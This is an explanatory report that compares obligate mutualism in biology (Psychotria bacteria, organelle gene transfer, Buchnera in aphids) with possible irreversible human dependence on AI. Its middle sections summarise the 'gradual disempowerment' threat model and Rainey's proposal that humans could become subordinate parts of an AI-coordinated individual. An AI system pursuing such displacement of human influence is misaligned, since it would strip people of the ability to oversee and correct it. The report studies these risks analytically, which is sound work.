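# Can human dependence on AI become irreversible? Evidence from obligate mutualism

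## The question and the argument it tests

Obligate mutualism is a partnership between two species that benefits both and that at least one of them needs in order to survive or reproduce. The dependent species' ancestors could live without a partner. When the partner began to supply something they had been making or doing for themselves, they lost the unused ability over many generations, until they could no longer survive or reproduce alone.

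People now hand over a growing share of their work and judgment to artificial intelligence (AI), and this report asks whether that dependence could become irreversible. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that humanity could permanently lose its influence as AI replaces people in the economy, culture and the state, without any sudden takeover. Parts of that argument can be checked against biology, where some dependent partners never regained their independence and others did.

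Plants of the genus *Psychotria* can no longer develop without their bacterial partner. Gerardo and Hurst (2017), in *Q&A*, count experiments by Miehe and von Faber among the earliest on such dependence. Miehe and von Faber washed the seeds to remove the bacteria, and the plants failed to develop. Biologists later identified these bacteria as *Burkholderia*, which form nodules in the leaves of the adult plant and reach the next generation on the seeds.

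### Partners and their dependence

Symbiosis means one organism living with another for a considerable part of the other's life. Biologists call the larger organism the host and its partner, usually a microbe, the symbiont. Either may gain or lose. Zachar and Boza (2020), in *Endosymbiosis before eukaryotes*, use "symbiosis" for physical contact and dependence, and "mutualism" for the balance of costs and benefits. A parasite is therefore a symbiont too, but in a mutualism both partners gain more than they lose.

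A partner is obligate if it cannot survive or reproduce without the other, and facultative if it can. Nguyen, van Baalen and colleagues (2020) point out in *On the difficult evolutionary transition from the free-living lifestyle to obligate symbiosis* that need is often one-sided, so the labels apply to each partner separately. A parasite, for example, may be unable to complete its life cycle without a host, while the host would do better on its own. Dependence can also vary within one kind of partnership. In *Variation and asymmetry in host-symbiont dependence in a microbial symbiosis*, Minter, Lowe and colleagues (2018) paired the single-celled *Paramecium bursaria* with the alga *Chlorella*. In some pairs neither partner needed the other, in some both did, and in some only one did.

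Dependence is how much worse one partner does without the other, so it comes in degrees. In *The evolution of host-symbiont dependence*, Fisher, Henry and colleagues (2017) measure it as the drop in a host's fitness (its survival and reproduction) after the symbiont is removed. A large drop does not prove that the symbiont ever benefited the host. Gerardo and Hurst warn that a host may adapt to the mere presence of a microbe and then suffer without it, whether or not the microbe was originally useful. Similarly, someone who has arranged their working life around a tool can be helpless without it, even if the tool never improved their work.

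Why would an organism give up the ability to live alone, when a facultative partner has the best of both worlds? Nguyen and colleagues studied this with a simple model of a symbiont that spends part of its life free and part in a host. A new variant spreads when R₀, the average number of offspring it leaves, exceeds one:

R₀ = [ρ + βHτ / (ν − σ)] / (βH + μ)

Here ρ is the symbiont's rate of reproduction while free, μ its death rate while free, β the rate at which it finds hosts and H the density of unoccupied hosts. Inside a host it produces free-living offspring at the higher rate τ, dies at rate ν and multiplies together with the host at rate σ. If the symbiont could get better at finding hosts without reproducing less, selection would increase reproduction both inside and outside the host, and the symbiont would stay facultative. The model therefore assumes that effort spent on finding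 hosts reduces reproduction. Even then, completely abandoning independent reproduction is stable only if life inside the host is beneficial enough. Otherwise variants that keep some independence take over. For many parameter values the outcome was a facultative symbiont, so full dependence is far from inevitable.

How a symbiont gets from one host to the next also matters. Vertical transmission runs from parent to offspring and can happen outside the body. *Can a Symbiont (Also) Be Food?* describes how a firebug mother smears bacteria on her eggs and the hatchlings swallow the bacteria. In horizontal transmission, each host acquires its symbiont afresh from the surroundings or from hosts other than its parents. *Reconstitution and Transmission of Gut Microbiomes and Their Genes between Generations* summarises Russell's survey of 528 symbioses, in which 43% were strictly vertical, 21% strictly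 horizontal and 36% mixed. Gerardo and Hurst regard vertical transmission as the condition most favourable to mutualism. It ties the symbiont's prospects to those of its host, but it can also cut the symbiont off from others of its kind.

### How a capacity decays

Mutations damage genes in every generation. As long as an organism needs a gene, carriers of a broken copy leave fewer descendants, so natural selection removes the broken copies. Once a partner performs the gene's function instead, a broken copy does its carrier little or no harm and can spread by chance. Biologists call this weakening of natural selection "relaxed selection". If selection on a set of genes relaxes completely, theory predicts that all of them will eventually stop functioning, according to *Contrasting Gene Decay in Subterranean Vertebrates*, a paper on cavefish and burrowing mammals.

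Humans, for example, cannot make vitamin C. *Loss, persistence and reversal of phenotypic traits* (Forni, Fusco and colleagues, 2026) attributes this to a mutation in our primate ancestors that disrupted the gene for the last enzyme in the pathway. The other genes in the pathway remain intact because they are essential elsewhere in the body. Loss tends to be faster when keeping an unused trait is a disadvantage. In the cavefish *Astyanax mexicanus*, selection appears to have favoured the breakdown of genes for eyes and pigment, which are a disadvantage in the dark.

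Relaxed selection degrades what an organism no longer needs, but another process, Muller's ratchet, can degrade genes that it still needs. The ratchet works in small populations whose members do not exchange genes. At any time, some individuals carry the fewest harmful mutations. If by chance they all die without leaving offspring with equally few, the population loses its best genome. Metzger and Eule (2013), in *Distribution of the Fittest Individuals and the Rate of Muller's Ratchet*, call each such loss a "click". A mutation that exactly repairs the damage is very unlikely, so the next-best group becomes the best until it is lost in the same way.

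The speed of the ratchet depends on the size of the fittest group. In the standard model, this group averages N·e^(−U/s), where N is the population, U is the number of new harmful mutations per genome in each generation, and s is the fraction by which each mutation reduces fitness. Takeuchi, Kaneko and Koonin (2013), in *Horizontal Gene Transfer Can Rescue Prokaryotes from Muller's Ratchet*, simulated 100,000 cells with s at 1%. With U at 0.046, the fittest group has about 1,000 cells and the ratchet clicks slowly. With U at 0.069, the group has about 100 cells and the ratchet clicks fast. At the lower mutation rate but with a population of only 1,000, the formula gives a fittest group of ten cells, which chance can easily wipe out. Bacteria that live inside a host's cells face this risk because only a few of them found each new population and they rarely meet outsiders.

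Gene exchange can stop the ratchet. In simulations by Takeuchi and colleagues, cells that picked up DNA from dead neighbours could rebuild a clean genome, even though the dead cells carried more mutations than the living ones. A population split into sixteen groups resisted the ratchet better than a single population of the same total size, if DNA moved quickly enough between groups. But once every cell carries the same mutation, exchange generally cannot help, because no intact copy is left.

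### What "irreversible" can mean

Biologists long treated the loss of a complex trait as final. Dollo's law, in its original form, holds that an organism cannot return, even partially, to a state its ancestors passed through. Forni and colleagues collect many apparent exceptions. Frogs of the genus *Gastrotheca* regained teeth in the lower jaw after about 200 million years without them, far longer than the decay of genes would suggest is possible. In computer simulations, the chance of reviving a long gene falls steeply after about a million years, and *The Gastric Phenotype in the Cypriniform Loaches* cites work by Marshall and co-workers suggesting that a lost form is highly unlikely to return after ten million years. The likely explanation is that the frogs never stopped growing teeth in the upper jaw, so the genetic machinery stayed in use even while the lower jaw had no teeth.

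We therefore need to say for whom a dependence is irreversible. A single washed *Psychotria* seed cannot be saved unless someone puts the bacteria back. A population can recover a capacity that some of its members still have, while a lineage that has lost every working copy must evolve the capacity again or obtain it from outside. The same distinctions apply to human skills. A worker who loses a skill through lack of practice after a machine takes over the task (known as deskilling) can often relearn it from colleagues. If the last practitioners have died, a society has to reconstruct the skill from records or by trial and error. The time available also matters, because a recovery that takes two generations does not help a hospital that needs surgeons this year.

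A dependence counts here as reversible if people (or organisms) can end it by regaining or replacing the lost capacity, within a stated time and with a stated amount of resources. Lock-in means that ending the dependence is impossible or takes too many resources for anyone to do it. Vitamin C shows why the definition includes replacement. Humans cannot make the vitamin, but many foods contain it, so losing the ability has not tied people to any single supplier.

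Political power needs a similar test. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), a study of how civilisation might fail, counts disempowerment as permanent only if humans have lost meaningful influence and have no realistic means of restoring it. By this test, people could be numerous and prosperous yet permanently disempowered.

### The argument for gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* appeared in January 2025. Kulveit and colleagues use "alignment" for the degree to which a system satisfies what humans want, and they apply the word to markets and governments as well as to AI. Their argument has six steps:

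1. Large societal systems, such as economies and governments, currently serve human preferences fairly well, but nothing in their nature guarantees this.
2. Two things keep them in line. People steer them deliberately, for example by voting or by choosing what to buy. The systems also rely on human labour and thought, which gives them a reason to look after the people who provide these.
3. If AI provides the labour and thought instead, both kinds of control weaken, and the systems may drift away from what people want.
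4. Some systems already reward outcomes that are bad for people. AI may pursue those rewards more effectively than humans have.
5. Trouble spreads from one system to another. A company enriched by automation can pay for lobbying, and friendlier regulation can then enrich it further.
6. If the systems drift far enough, especially together, humans will probably be unable to command resources or influence outcomes, and may not even be able to keep themselves alive.

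The argument depends mostly on its second step. According to the paper, the implicit kind of control is hard to appreciate because nobody has ever seen a society without it. In the United States, about 60% of national income has gone to labour for over a century, and consumer spending makes up around 70% of the economy. Workers earn money because others need their work, and they spend it on what they want, so production largely follows human wants without anyone planning it.

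States have relied on their people for taxes, soldiers and officials. A government that needed educated workers and a motivated army had reason to build schools and extend political rights. Even a totalitarian state needs people to staff its security forces, and they can refuse an order. The argument about culture already uses an analogy from biology. Some ideas spread because they benefit their human hosts and others because they exploit them, much as mutualists and parasites do. Both kinds have needed living humans to carry them, which limited how much harm an idea could do. AI systems that create ideas and pass them on to one another would remove that limit.

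Earlier machines took over narrow tasks, and people could move to others. Kulveit and colleagues think AI is different because it may compete with humans at nearly all cognitive work. This could happen without any AI system scheming, even if each did just what its operator asked. Firms that insist on close human oversight would lose ground to firms that do not, and governments face the same pressure from rival states. The argument assumes that AI keeps improving. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, focuses on that assumption.

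Human abilities may start to decline before AI has replaced them. The paper calls this anticipatory disinvestment. Once a task looks likely to be automated, a student has less reason to spend years learning it and an employer has less reason to pay for the training. Money and effort go into AI instead, and the resulting shortage of skilled people makes automation more necessary. The process resembles relaxed selection, except that natural selection responds only to present conditions, while people can abandon a skill because of a forecast that may be wrong.

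For the state, the argument's main precedent is the rentier state, a country whose government lives on outside income such as oil revenue. Such a government needs less tax from its citizens, and citizens who pay little tax take less part in politics. It can also use the income to keep the elites and the army loyal. A government that drew most of its revenue from AI companies would be in a similar position. Redistributing the money would keep people fed, but it would also leave them dependent on a state that no longer needed them.

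The argument leaves open how bad the result would be. In relative disempowerment, humans keep their wealth or even grow richer while their share of influence shrinks. Labour's share of national income falls towards zero, and people live on investments or public payments while AI systems make a growing share of economic decisions. Elections continue, but politicians turn to AI for advice on which laws to pass and how to write them. The ordinary warning signs might not appear. In the paper's simplified model, wages rise early in automation and collapse only later, though still before automation is complete.

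Absolute disempowerment means that people struggle to meet basic needs in a nominally rich economy. AI-run businesses could outbid them for land, energy and raw materials, and the supply chains that keep humans alive could decline for lack of paying customers. The paper compares such people to cattle on an industrial farm, fed and housed by systems they neither understand nor influence.

The paper describes the loss as "effectively irreversible". No law of nature would forbid a recovery, but the usual remedies depend on the same usefulness that people would have lost. Strikers have leverage only while their employer cannot replace them, and a protest is far weaker against an automated security force that can predict unrest and has no officers who might hesitate. Past regimes that failed to support basic human needs eventually collapsed because they still depended on people, but an automated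 state might not. Any country that held back on its own would risk falling behind those that did not, and the authors add that some of the harms may be hard even to recognise. They believe that intervention is still possible today.

### Needing AI and no longer being needed

J. C. R. Licklider's 1960 paper *Man-Computer Symbiosis* opens with the fig tree and a particular wasp. The tree cannot reproduce without the wasp, and the wasp cannot eat without the tree. Licklider used this mutualism as a model for cooperation between people and machines. The obvious worry is that people will become like the wasp, unable to live without their partner.

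That worry is about humans needing AI, and its measure is how much worse people would do if the AI disappeared. Kulveit and colleagues are mainly concerned with institutions that no longer need humans. The measure there is how much worse a company, an army or a government would do if the people disappeared.

Dependence and disempowerment can each exist without the other. City dwellers cannot do without electricity, but the power company needs them as customers and some of them as workers. A herder in an oil-rich autocracy may feed a family without outside help but have no say in what the government does. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* describes a path from delegation to disempowerment without implying that dependence must lead there.

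*Gradual Disempowerment* describes a future that, in biological terms, is a mutualism in which one side stops depending on the other. Figs and fig wasps each lose if the other dies out, which gives both some security. Humans would lose that security if institutions could run without them, and their position would be even weaker if they had meanwhile become unable to live without AI.

Parts of the paper discuss humans' need for AI. Anticipatory disinvestment reduces what people can do for themselves, and the authors expect that laws may become too complex to follow without an AI's help, much as people already need lawyers in court. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use AI assistants, links the two conditions. It argues that workers will probably compete with teams of humans and AI assistants before they compete with autonomous AI. If these teams win because they are more efficient,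 but their work reflects human values less faithfully, people will begin to lose influence while they still have jobs.

Ending the two conditions would take different measures. People who need AI could relearn a skill, keep it in practice or find another supplier. People whom institutions no longer need may not benefit from more skill if AI does the same work more cheaply. They would need influence that does not depend on being useful, for instance through laws that reserve certain decisions for humans. Kulveit and colleagues recommend rules of this kind but expect limits on AI's influence to serve mostly as stopgaps, because the more value people give up by following a rule, the stronger their incentive to get around it.

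## Mitochondria and chloroplasts: capacities moved to the host

A fig tree and its wasps are still separate organisms. Mitochondria and chloroplasts also began as independent partners, but over more than a billion years they have become organelles, which are working parts of other cells. Mitochondria descend from an alphaproteobacterium and provide most complex cells with usable energy. Chloroplasts descend from a cyanobacterium and carry out photosynthesis in plants and algae. Chloroplasts are one kind of plastid, and some other plastids no longer photosynthesise. Biologists know of no mitochondrion or plastid that has returned to living independently.

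Organelles have too few genes to live alone. Kelly (2021), in *The economics of organellar gene loss and endosymbiotic gene transfer*, reports that their genomes contain fewer than 5% of the genes found in free-living relatives of the original bacteria. Human mitochondria and plant chloroplasts each contain more than 1,000 proteins but have fewer than 100 genes of their own. The host cell makes the rest of the proteins, which are more than 95% of the total in mitochondria according to *A mitochondrion-free eukaryote contains proteins capable of import*. Karnkowska and Hampl (2016), in *The curious case of vanishing mitochondria*, estimate that 1,000 to 3,000 genes disappeared or moved to the host's nucleus as the bacterium became an organelle.

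Biologists call the movement of organelle genes to the nucleus endosymbiotic gene transfer. When a gene decays without being transferred, as many have in the bacteria of sap-feeding insects, the symbiont's lineage loses the capacity that gene provided. After a transfer, the cell as a whole keeps the capacity, but the organelle depends on the host to supply it.

### How a gene moves

A complete transfer takes seven steps:

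1. An organelle ruptures and its DNA spills into the cell. The cell has other organelles with intact genomes, so it loses no capacity.
2. Some of the DNA enters the nucleus. If it does not join a chromosome, it disappears as the cells divide.
3. The DNA joins a chromosome at a point where both strands have broken and the cell is repairing them. A later deletion can remove it again.
4. The gene gains a promoter, the stretch of DNA that switches a gene on. A bacterial gene rarely lands next to a suitable one, so activation usually has to wait for a chance rearrangement of the chromosome. Another mutation can silence the gene again.
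5. The gene gains a targeting signal, an extra sequence that directs its protein to the organelle. Without the signal, the protein stays elsewhere in the cell.
6. Protein complexes in the organelle's membranes recognise the signal and let the protein in. Two copies of the gene now do the same job, and the cell can afford to lose either.
7. The organelle's copy decays under relaxed selection, or a deletion removes it.

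Until the seventh step, the cell can easily reverse the transfer because the organelle still has the original gene. Once no organelle in the population has a working copy, the gene would have to travel back from the nucleus. *Nuclear Integrants of Organellar DNA Contribute to Genome Structure and Evolution* (Zhang, Dong and colleagues, 2020) lists five of the six possible directions of DNA transfer between nucleus, mitochondrion and plastid as observed. Transfer from nucleus to mitochondrion is on the list but rare, and transfer from nucleus to plastid is the one missing. A returning gene would also need control sequences that work in the organelle. To live alone again, the organelle would have to recover hundreds of genes in this way.

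Some transferred genes now have new functions. *Instability of Plastid DNA in the Nuclear Genome* (Sheppard and Timmis, 2009) gives an estimate that about 18% of the nuclear genes in *Arabidopsis*, a small plant that geneticists often study, come from the plastid's ancestor. Many of the proteins these genes encode never go to the plastid. The host has therefore gained capacities of its own from the partnership, and moving those genes back to the plastid would now harm it.

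### Measuring transfer in tobacco

Gene transfer still happens often enough to measure. Two laboratories inserted a gene for resistance to the antibiotic kanamycin into the plastids of tobacco plants. The gene had a promoter that works only in the nucleus, so a cell could survive kanamycin only if the gene had moved there. Zhang and colleagues summarise results showing that this happened in about one in 16,000 pollen grains and one in five million somatic (body) cells. Another measurement found transfer in one in 11,000 pollen grains and one in 273,000 ovules. The rate may be higher in pollen because chloroplast DNA tends to break down there. The true rates are probably higher than those measured, since the method misses transferred DNA that does not include the resistance gene.

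However, the experiments cover only the first three steps. The resistance gene already had a nuclear promoter, and its protein did not need to return to the plastid. Complete transfers of working genes are much rarer.

Most of the DNA that reaches the nucleus is later lost. Sheppard and Timmis followed nine tobacco plants in which the resistance gene had recently moved to the nucleus. If the gene were stable, three quarters of each plant's self-fertilised offspring should have been resistant. Four plants came close to this. In another four, the proportion varied between seed capsules on the same plant, and some capsules from three of them produced no resistant seedlings. The ninth plant produced only about half. Genetic tests showed that the plants had lost the gene rather than switched it off. In rice, about 80% of inserted plastid DNA disappears within a million years, according to Zhang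 and colleagues.

In *Suppression of plastid-to-nucleus gene transfer by DNA double-strand break repair*, Gonzalez-Duran, Kroop and colleagues (2025) found that a cell's ordinary DNA repair prevents many transfers. They disabled one or the other of two repair pathways in tobacco, then kept 20,813 leaf pieces, containing about a billion cells, on kanamycin for around 120 days. Stable transfers were significantly more common in the repair-deficient plants. In pollen, the rate rose 5- to 20-fold.

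In some pieces of leaf in the leaf experiment, the resistance gene reached the nucleus but did not join a chromosome, so the resistance was temporary. Temporary and stable cases together were about as common in normal plants as in repair-deficient ones, so similar amounts of DNA must have been reaching the nucleus in both. More of it joined chromosomes in the repair-deficient plants, probably because breaks stayed open longer. Seedlings lacking both repair pathways died, and integration itself probably needs at least one of them.

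Gonzalez-Duran and colleagues also found that transfers accumulated steadily throughout the experiment, so the rate per cell depends on how long the experiment lasts. The earlier figure of one in five million came from a 60-day experiment. About a third of the new lines passed on resistance less often than expected, mostly because they had lost the gene, which agrees with the earlier evidence of instability.

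The process also occurs outside plants. Picard's *Mitochondrial DNA Changes Our Genome* describes work from his laboratory in which mitochondrial DNA inserted itself into the chromosomes of cultured human cells within weeks.

### Why most genes moved and some stayed

With so much DNA arriving, some genes would have ended up in the nucleus by chance alone. The move may also have advantages. Nuclear genes recombine during sexual reproduction, which protects them from Muller's ratchet, and the host may gain more control over the organelle. Kelly doubts that these explanations are sufficient. Chloroplasts seem largely to escape the ratchet without moving their genes, and mutation rates in organelles are often no higher than in the nucleus.

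Kelly proposes that transfer also saves energy. A cell usually has two copies of each nuclear gene but hundreds or thousands of copies of its organelle genomes. A human cell has about 5,000 copies of the mitochondrial genome, so moving a gene of 1,000 DNA letters to the nucleus spares the cell about five million letters of DNA. The same move saves about 200,000 letters in yeast. Against this, the cell must pay to import the protein. Leaving aside the cost of building the import machinery, which Kelly's calculations include, transfer saves energy if

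D(organelle) − D(nucleus) > P × L × c

Here D is the energy used for all the cell's copies of the gene in each location, P is the number of protein molecules the organelle needs, L is the protein's length in amino acids, and c is the energy used per amino acid to import the protein. Estimates of c range from 0.05 to 5 units of ATP, the molecule that carries energy in cells. At 2 units, importing one protein molecule 333 amino acids long takes about 670 units. Keeping a gene in the nucleus therefore takes less energy than leaving it in the organelle when its protein is scarce, but can take more when the protein is very abundant.

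Kelly applied this calculation to two living bacteria related to the ancestors of mitochondria and chloroplasts, using measured amounts of each protein. For most genes, transfer saved energy across a wide range of cell sizes and of the energy needed to import proteins. It still saved energy for most genes when the cell replaced its organelle proteins 50 times between divisions, provided the organelle genome had many copies. Transfer could therefore have benefited early cells, but the calculation uses numbers of genome copies from modern cells. Saving energy may have been only one of several causes of transfer.

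High abundance is one possible reason for a gene to stay in the organelle. Another is that some proteins repel water, so they are hard to move through membranes and may end up in the wrong part of the cell. A third is control, because the chemical reactions that release energy can change quickly and an organelle with its own genes can respond on the spot.

García Pascual, Nordbotten and Johnston (2023), in *Cellular and environmental dynamics influence species-specific extents of organelle gene retention*, built a model of this trade-off. In the model, a gene in the organelle responds directly to changes in energy demand, but some of its copies are damaged. A gene in the nucleus is intact, but its protein takes time to reach the organelle and some of it breaks down on the way. The better location is the one that leaves the smaller gap between the energy machinery a cell needs and what it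 has. The model predicts that species keep the most organelle genes where demand swings widely at an intermediate frequency, as it does with daylight or tides.

The gene counts fit this prediction fairly well. Some red algae, which live through cycles of daylight and tides, keep over 200 protein-coding genes in their plastids. Human mitochondria keep 13, while those of some single-celled organisms called jakobids keep over 60. Parasites keep very few, but they can draw on their host's metabolism, so steady conditions may not be the only reason. Keeping a few genes for local control does not preserve independence, because thirteen proteins can help regulate energy production but are far too few to run a bacterium.

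### A cell that lost its mitochondria

The host also became dependent. Until 2016, every complex cell that biologists had studied closely had mitochondria or some reduced form of them. Cells kept the organelle even in places with little oxygen, where it may produce no energy. The usual explanation was that the organelle assembles iron-sulphur clusters, small groups of atoms that many essential proteins contain.

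Karnkowska, Vacek and colleagues (2016), in *A Eukaryote without a Mitochondrial Organelle*, found an exception in *Monocercomonoides*, a single-celled organism that lives in animal guts. They sequenced its genome, searched for the proteins that mitochondria use for import, transport and iron-sulphur assembly, and found none. Such a search can miss genes that have changed beyond recognition, so they tested the method on the Golgi complex, another structure that nobody had seen in these cells, and found many Golgi proteins.

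*Monocercomonoides* gets its energy by breaking down sugar outside any organelle. It makes iron-sulphur clusters with a set of proteins called the SUF system, whose genes its ancestors acquired from bacteria. Karnkowska and Hampl point out that a relative, *Paratrimastix pyriformis*, has the SUF genes and lacks the usual mitochondrial pathway, but still has a reduced mitochondrion. Their common ancestor therefore probably had the SUF system before the *Monocercomonoides* lineage lost its mitochondrion. *Fe–S cluster assembly in the supergroup Excavata* reaches the same conclusion about the order of events.

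This lineage probably once had mitochondria. Its relatives have reduced mitochondria, and *Phylogenetic ancestry of Metamonada proteins points to a common origin of mitochondria* finds proteins of alphaproteobacterial descent concentrated in those organelles. Novák, Treitli and colleagues (2023), in *Genomics of Preaxostyla Flagellates Illuminates the Path Towards the Loss of Mitochondria*, found no sign of mitochondria in three species of the group that includes *Monocercomonoides*. They date the loss to about 100 million years ago, so cells have survived without mitochondria for a very long time.

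Replacing one function of an organelle is not always enough for a cell to lose it. The human parasite *Entamoeba histolytica* also acquired a bacterial system for making iron-sulphur clusters, and probably runs it outside its remnant mitochondrion. It still has the remnant, apparently because the remnant makes sulphur compounds the parasite needs to form protective cysts. In 2016 Karnkowska and Hampl knew of only three well-documented losses of an organelle, two of which involved plastids. One of those two lineages relied on its host for what the plastid had supplied, and the other had kept versions of the necessary pathways elsewhere in the cell.

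A host can therefore end its dependence on an organelle by replacing the organelle's function, though this happens very rarely and over evolutionary time. The mitochondrion disappeared from that lineage because the host no longer needed it, and did not regain its own independence.

### Humans in the mitochondrion's place

The evolutionary biologist Paul Rainey has proposed that people and AI could undergo a merger like the one that produced the complex cell. Biologists call such an event a transition in individuality, in which things that used to reproduce separately become parts of a larger unit and natural selection begins to act on the unit as a whole.

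Rainey (2023), in *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI*, argues that outside rules could start the process. Suppose a law required everyone to carry an AI device and required parents to copy its contents to their children's devices. Children would then inherit their parents' AI along with their genes. If some combinations of person and AI left more descendants than others, selection would act on the combinations. The AI depends on people from the beginning. Rainey expects continued selection to make people depend on the AI too, and the arrangement might eventually persist without the law.

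To show that outside rules can work this way, Rainey describes an experiment with two strains of bacteria, one glowing red and the other green. Every 48 hours, the experimenters picked the 30 communities out of 60 that were closest to an equal mixture and used each to found two new ones. After 35 rounds, the communities were still mixed. When communities were chosen at random instead, the faster-growing green strain took over. The experiment shows that selection between groups can overcome competition within them. It did not show the two strains becoming dependent on each other, though Rainey expects that they would, based on mathematical models.

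Rainey and Michael Hochberg developed the idea in a 2025 opinion article in PNAS. *Could humans and AI become a new evolutionary individual?* (Bownds, 2025) reprints the article's opening, which imagines a worldwide AI system that is "nonreplicating, yet unified in function". *Between Cooperation and Convergence* (Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology, 2025) describes a division of labour in which humans would provide reproduction and energy while AI handled information. According to *Could humans and AI become a new kind of evolutionary individual?* (Santa Fe Institute, 2025), humans could become subcomponents of an entity that AI coordinates. Hochberg considers such a change "neither anomalous nor necessarily threatening", since many earlier transitions also involved a loss of autonomy.

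The comparison with mitochondria is most explicit in Rainey (2026), *Autogenic transitions in individuality*. Two microbes merged to form the complex cell. One gave rise to the nucleus, and the other became the mitochondrion, which lost most of its genes and came under the nucleus's control. In a viewpoint article, Rainey (2023) describes mitochondria as "in essence, subservient" to the cell, even though they still have a genome. Rainey argues that having made AI would not guarantee humans the controlling role. If selection acted on the combination of humans and AI, control could go to whichever was better at coordinating it.

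### Whether people and AI reproduce as a unit

The whole argument depends on the combination reproducing and passing on its characteristics. Rainey (2026) considers three ways AI might become involved in human evolution.

In Route 1, AI systems don't reproduce but persist and change as developers retrain and update them. They influence which people do well, but human-AI pairs don't form lineages. Rainey places today's large language models in Route 1. In Route 2, AI systems copy themselves, vary and evolve as their own lineages, then form partnerships with people, much as two species do. In Route 3, children reliably receive an AI shaped by their parents' use, as under the imagined law. Only Routes 2 and 3 could produce a new evolutionary individual. Rainey mentions a borderline version of Route 1 in which institutions allow people to have children only in conjunction with a particular AI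 system.

Current AI fails the test mainly on inheritance, because its transmission is overwhelmingly horizontal rather than from parent to child. A company typically trains one model and offers it to millions of unrelated people. When the company replaces the model, parents and children move to the new version together, so a child's AI resembles the parents' no more than a stranger's. Saved conversations and personal settings distinguish one person's AI from another's, but children do not routinely inherit them. Rainey notes that parents sometimes hand down phones with their applications and data, which is a partial example at most. A model's success also depends on customers and developers, and hardly at all on how many children its users have.

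Companies also replace AI models within months or a few years, while a human generation takes decades. Selection could act on families with different AI systems only if those differences persisted for many generations.

Businesses might pass the test sooner than families. They already vary and compete, but they do not normally produce offspring that resemble them. Rainey suggests that this could change if a business stored its routines, training and decision rules in an AI system that others could copy. Each copy could recruit new workers and set up a similar business elsewhere. Competition would then favour the combinations of AI and workers that spread most reliably, and businesses would select, train or keep workers according to how well they followed the AI's routines. This could happen far faster than human evolution because nobody would need to have children. It is unclear whether copied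 businesses would stay similar enough for selection to shape them.

Rainey's proposal is speculative. The Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's *When does a tool become part of an individual?* (2026) stresses that Rainey's 2026 paper sets out conditions for recognising a transition but does not predict one. Meeting those conditions would not make the combination a single mind. Shi (2026), in *From evolutionary individuality to cognitive integration*, asks what further organisation a single mind would require.

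Gradual disempowerment does not require humans and AI to become one evolutionary individual, because institutions could stop needing people without that happening. Using AI also does not remove genes from the human population the way gene transfer removed them from mitochondria. The closest human equivalent of the seventh step would be losing the last teachers and records of a skill, after a period when both people and machines could do the work.

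Rainey's comparison is also less bleak in one respect than the future Kulveit and colleagues describe. Mitochondria are subordinate, but nearly all complex cells still need them. People whose work AI had fully replaced would be more like the mitochondria in the ancestors of *Monocercomonoides* once the host had acquired a substitute for the last essential thing they supplied.

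## Sap-feeding insects and their bacteria: decay and replacement

Cells have very rarely managed to live without mitochondria. Sap-feeding insects also depend on microbes inside their bodies, but they have replaced those microbes many times, so they offer more evidence about what replacement requires.

Plant sap contains too little of the ten essential amino acids, which insects need to build protein but cannot make. Aphids drink phloem sap, which carries sugar around the plant, and get the missing amino acids and some vitamins from the bacterium *Buchnera aphidicola*. *Buchnera* has also inspired a mathematical model of dependence on AI. Cicadas drink xylem sap, which rises from the roots and is even poorer in nutrients, and many rely on two bacteria, *Sulcia* and *Hodgkinia*. *A Study on Symbiotic Systems of Cicadas* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) reports that *Sulcia* makes eight of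 the ten amino acids, while *Hodgkinia* makes histidine, methionine and some vitamins. The insects house these bacteria in specialised cells, and mothers pass them on in their eggs.

*Buchnera* cannot grow outside aphids, and it relies on them for the final steps in making some of the amino acids it supplies. When researchers killed the bacteria with antibiotics, the aphids grew abnormally, failed to reproduce and died early, as Gil and Latorre (2019) recount in *Unity Makes Strength*. Bennett and Moran (2015) report in *Heritable symbiosis* that aphids without *Buchnera* produce few or no young even when their diet contains enough nutrients. Over about 150 million years, aphids have accumulated mutations that are harmless while the bacterium is present but may be harmful without it.

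The aphid's ancestors almost certainly could not make the essential amino acids either. During the partnership, aphids lost the ability to develop normally without a bacterium, so their dependence now goes beyond the service that *Buchnera* first provided.

### How Buchnera lost its genes

*Buchnera* descends from a free-living relative of the gut bacterium *Escherichia coli*. Its partnership with aphids began 100 to 250 million years ago, according to *Insect-bacteria parallel evolution in multiple-co-obligate-aphid association*. One *E. coli* strain has 4,418 genes (McCutcheon, McDonald and Moran 2009, *Origin of an Alternative Genetic Code*). Gil and Latorre report that the common ancestor of five living *Buchnera* strains had at least 646 genes, counting every gene found in any of the five. The strain in the cedar aphid has only 362 protein-coding genes.

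Most of the gene loss seems to have happened early, before the aphid lineages separated. *Comparative genomics of the primary endosymbiont Buchnera aphidicola in aphid hosts* pooled the genes of *Buchnera* from 72 kinds of aphid and found only 684 different genes, 256 of them shared by all the strains. If the lineages had separated while *Buchnera* still had thousands of genes, the strains would probably have kept different sets, and the total would be much larger.

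Some genes disappeared through disuse. An insect cell provides a steady supply of nutrients, so a bacterium living there can lose the genes for making them with little harm. Disuse can also affect the genes that serve the host. In some aphids that live in galls (swellings they cause on plants), *Buchnera* can no longer make certain nutrients, probably because the sap in galls is richer. Bennett and Moran point out that the aphids then depend on that richer sap and may be unable to return to a wider range of plants.

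*Buchnera* also accumulated random damage in other genes that it still needed, because its small, isolated populations are exposed to Muller's ratchet. According to Bennett and Moran, this damage shows in *Buchnera*'s proteins, which are less stable than those of free-living relatives, and the bacterium compensates by constantly making large amounts of a chaperone, a protein that helps others keep their shape. *E. coli* makes as much only under extreme heat. *Buchnera* numbers still collapse after heat exposure, and temperatures that kill such bacteria do not always kill the insect.

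Two other partnerships suggest that isolation from other bacteria contributes more to genome decay than living inside a host's cells does. An ancient bacterium in earthworms reaches the next generation from both parents and still takes up foreign DNA, and its genome has not shrunk. A stinkbug's bacterium lives outside its host's cells but passes only from mother to young, and its genome has decayed. However, the two partnerships also differ in other ways.

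*Serratia symbiotica*, another bacterium found in aphids, illustrates the stages of decline. Its strains are relatives rather than successive generations of one lineage, but Gil and Latorre describe a clear trend:

| Bacterium or host | Relationship with the host | Genome size (million DNA letters) |
|---|---|---|
| *Serratia marcescens* | Free-living relative | 5.11 |
| Black bean aphid | Facultative; the bacterium still grows in culture | 3.58 |
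| Pea aphid | Facultative | 2.57 |
| Cedar aphid | Obligate, alongside *Buchnera* | 1.76 |
| Giant willow aphid | Obligate, alongside *Buchnera* | 0.65 |

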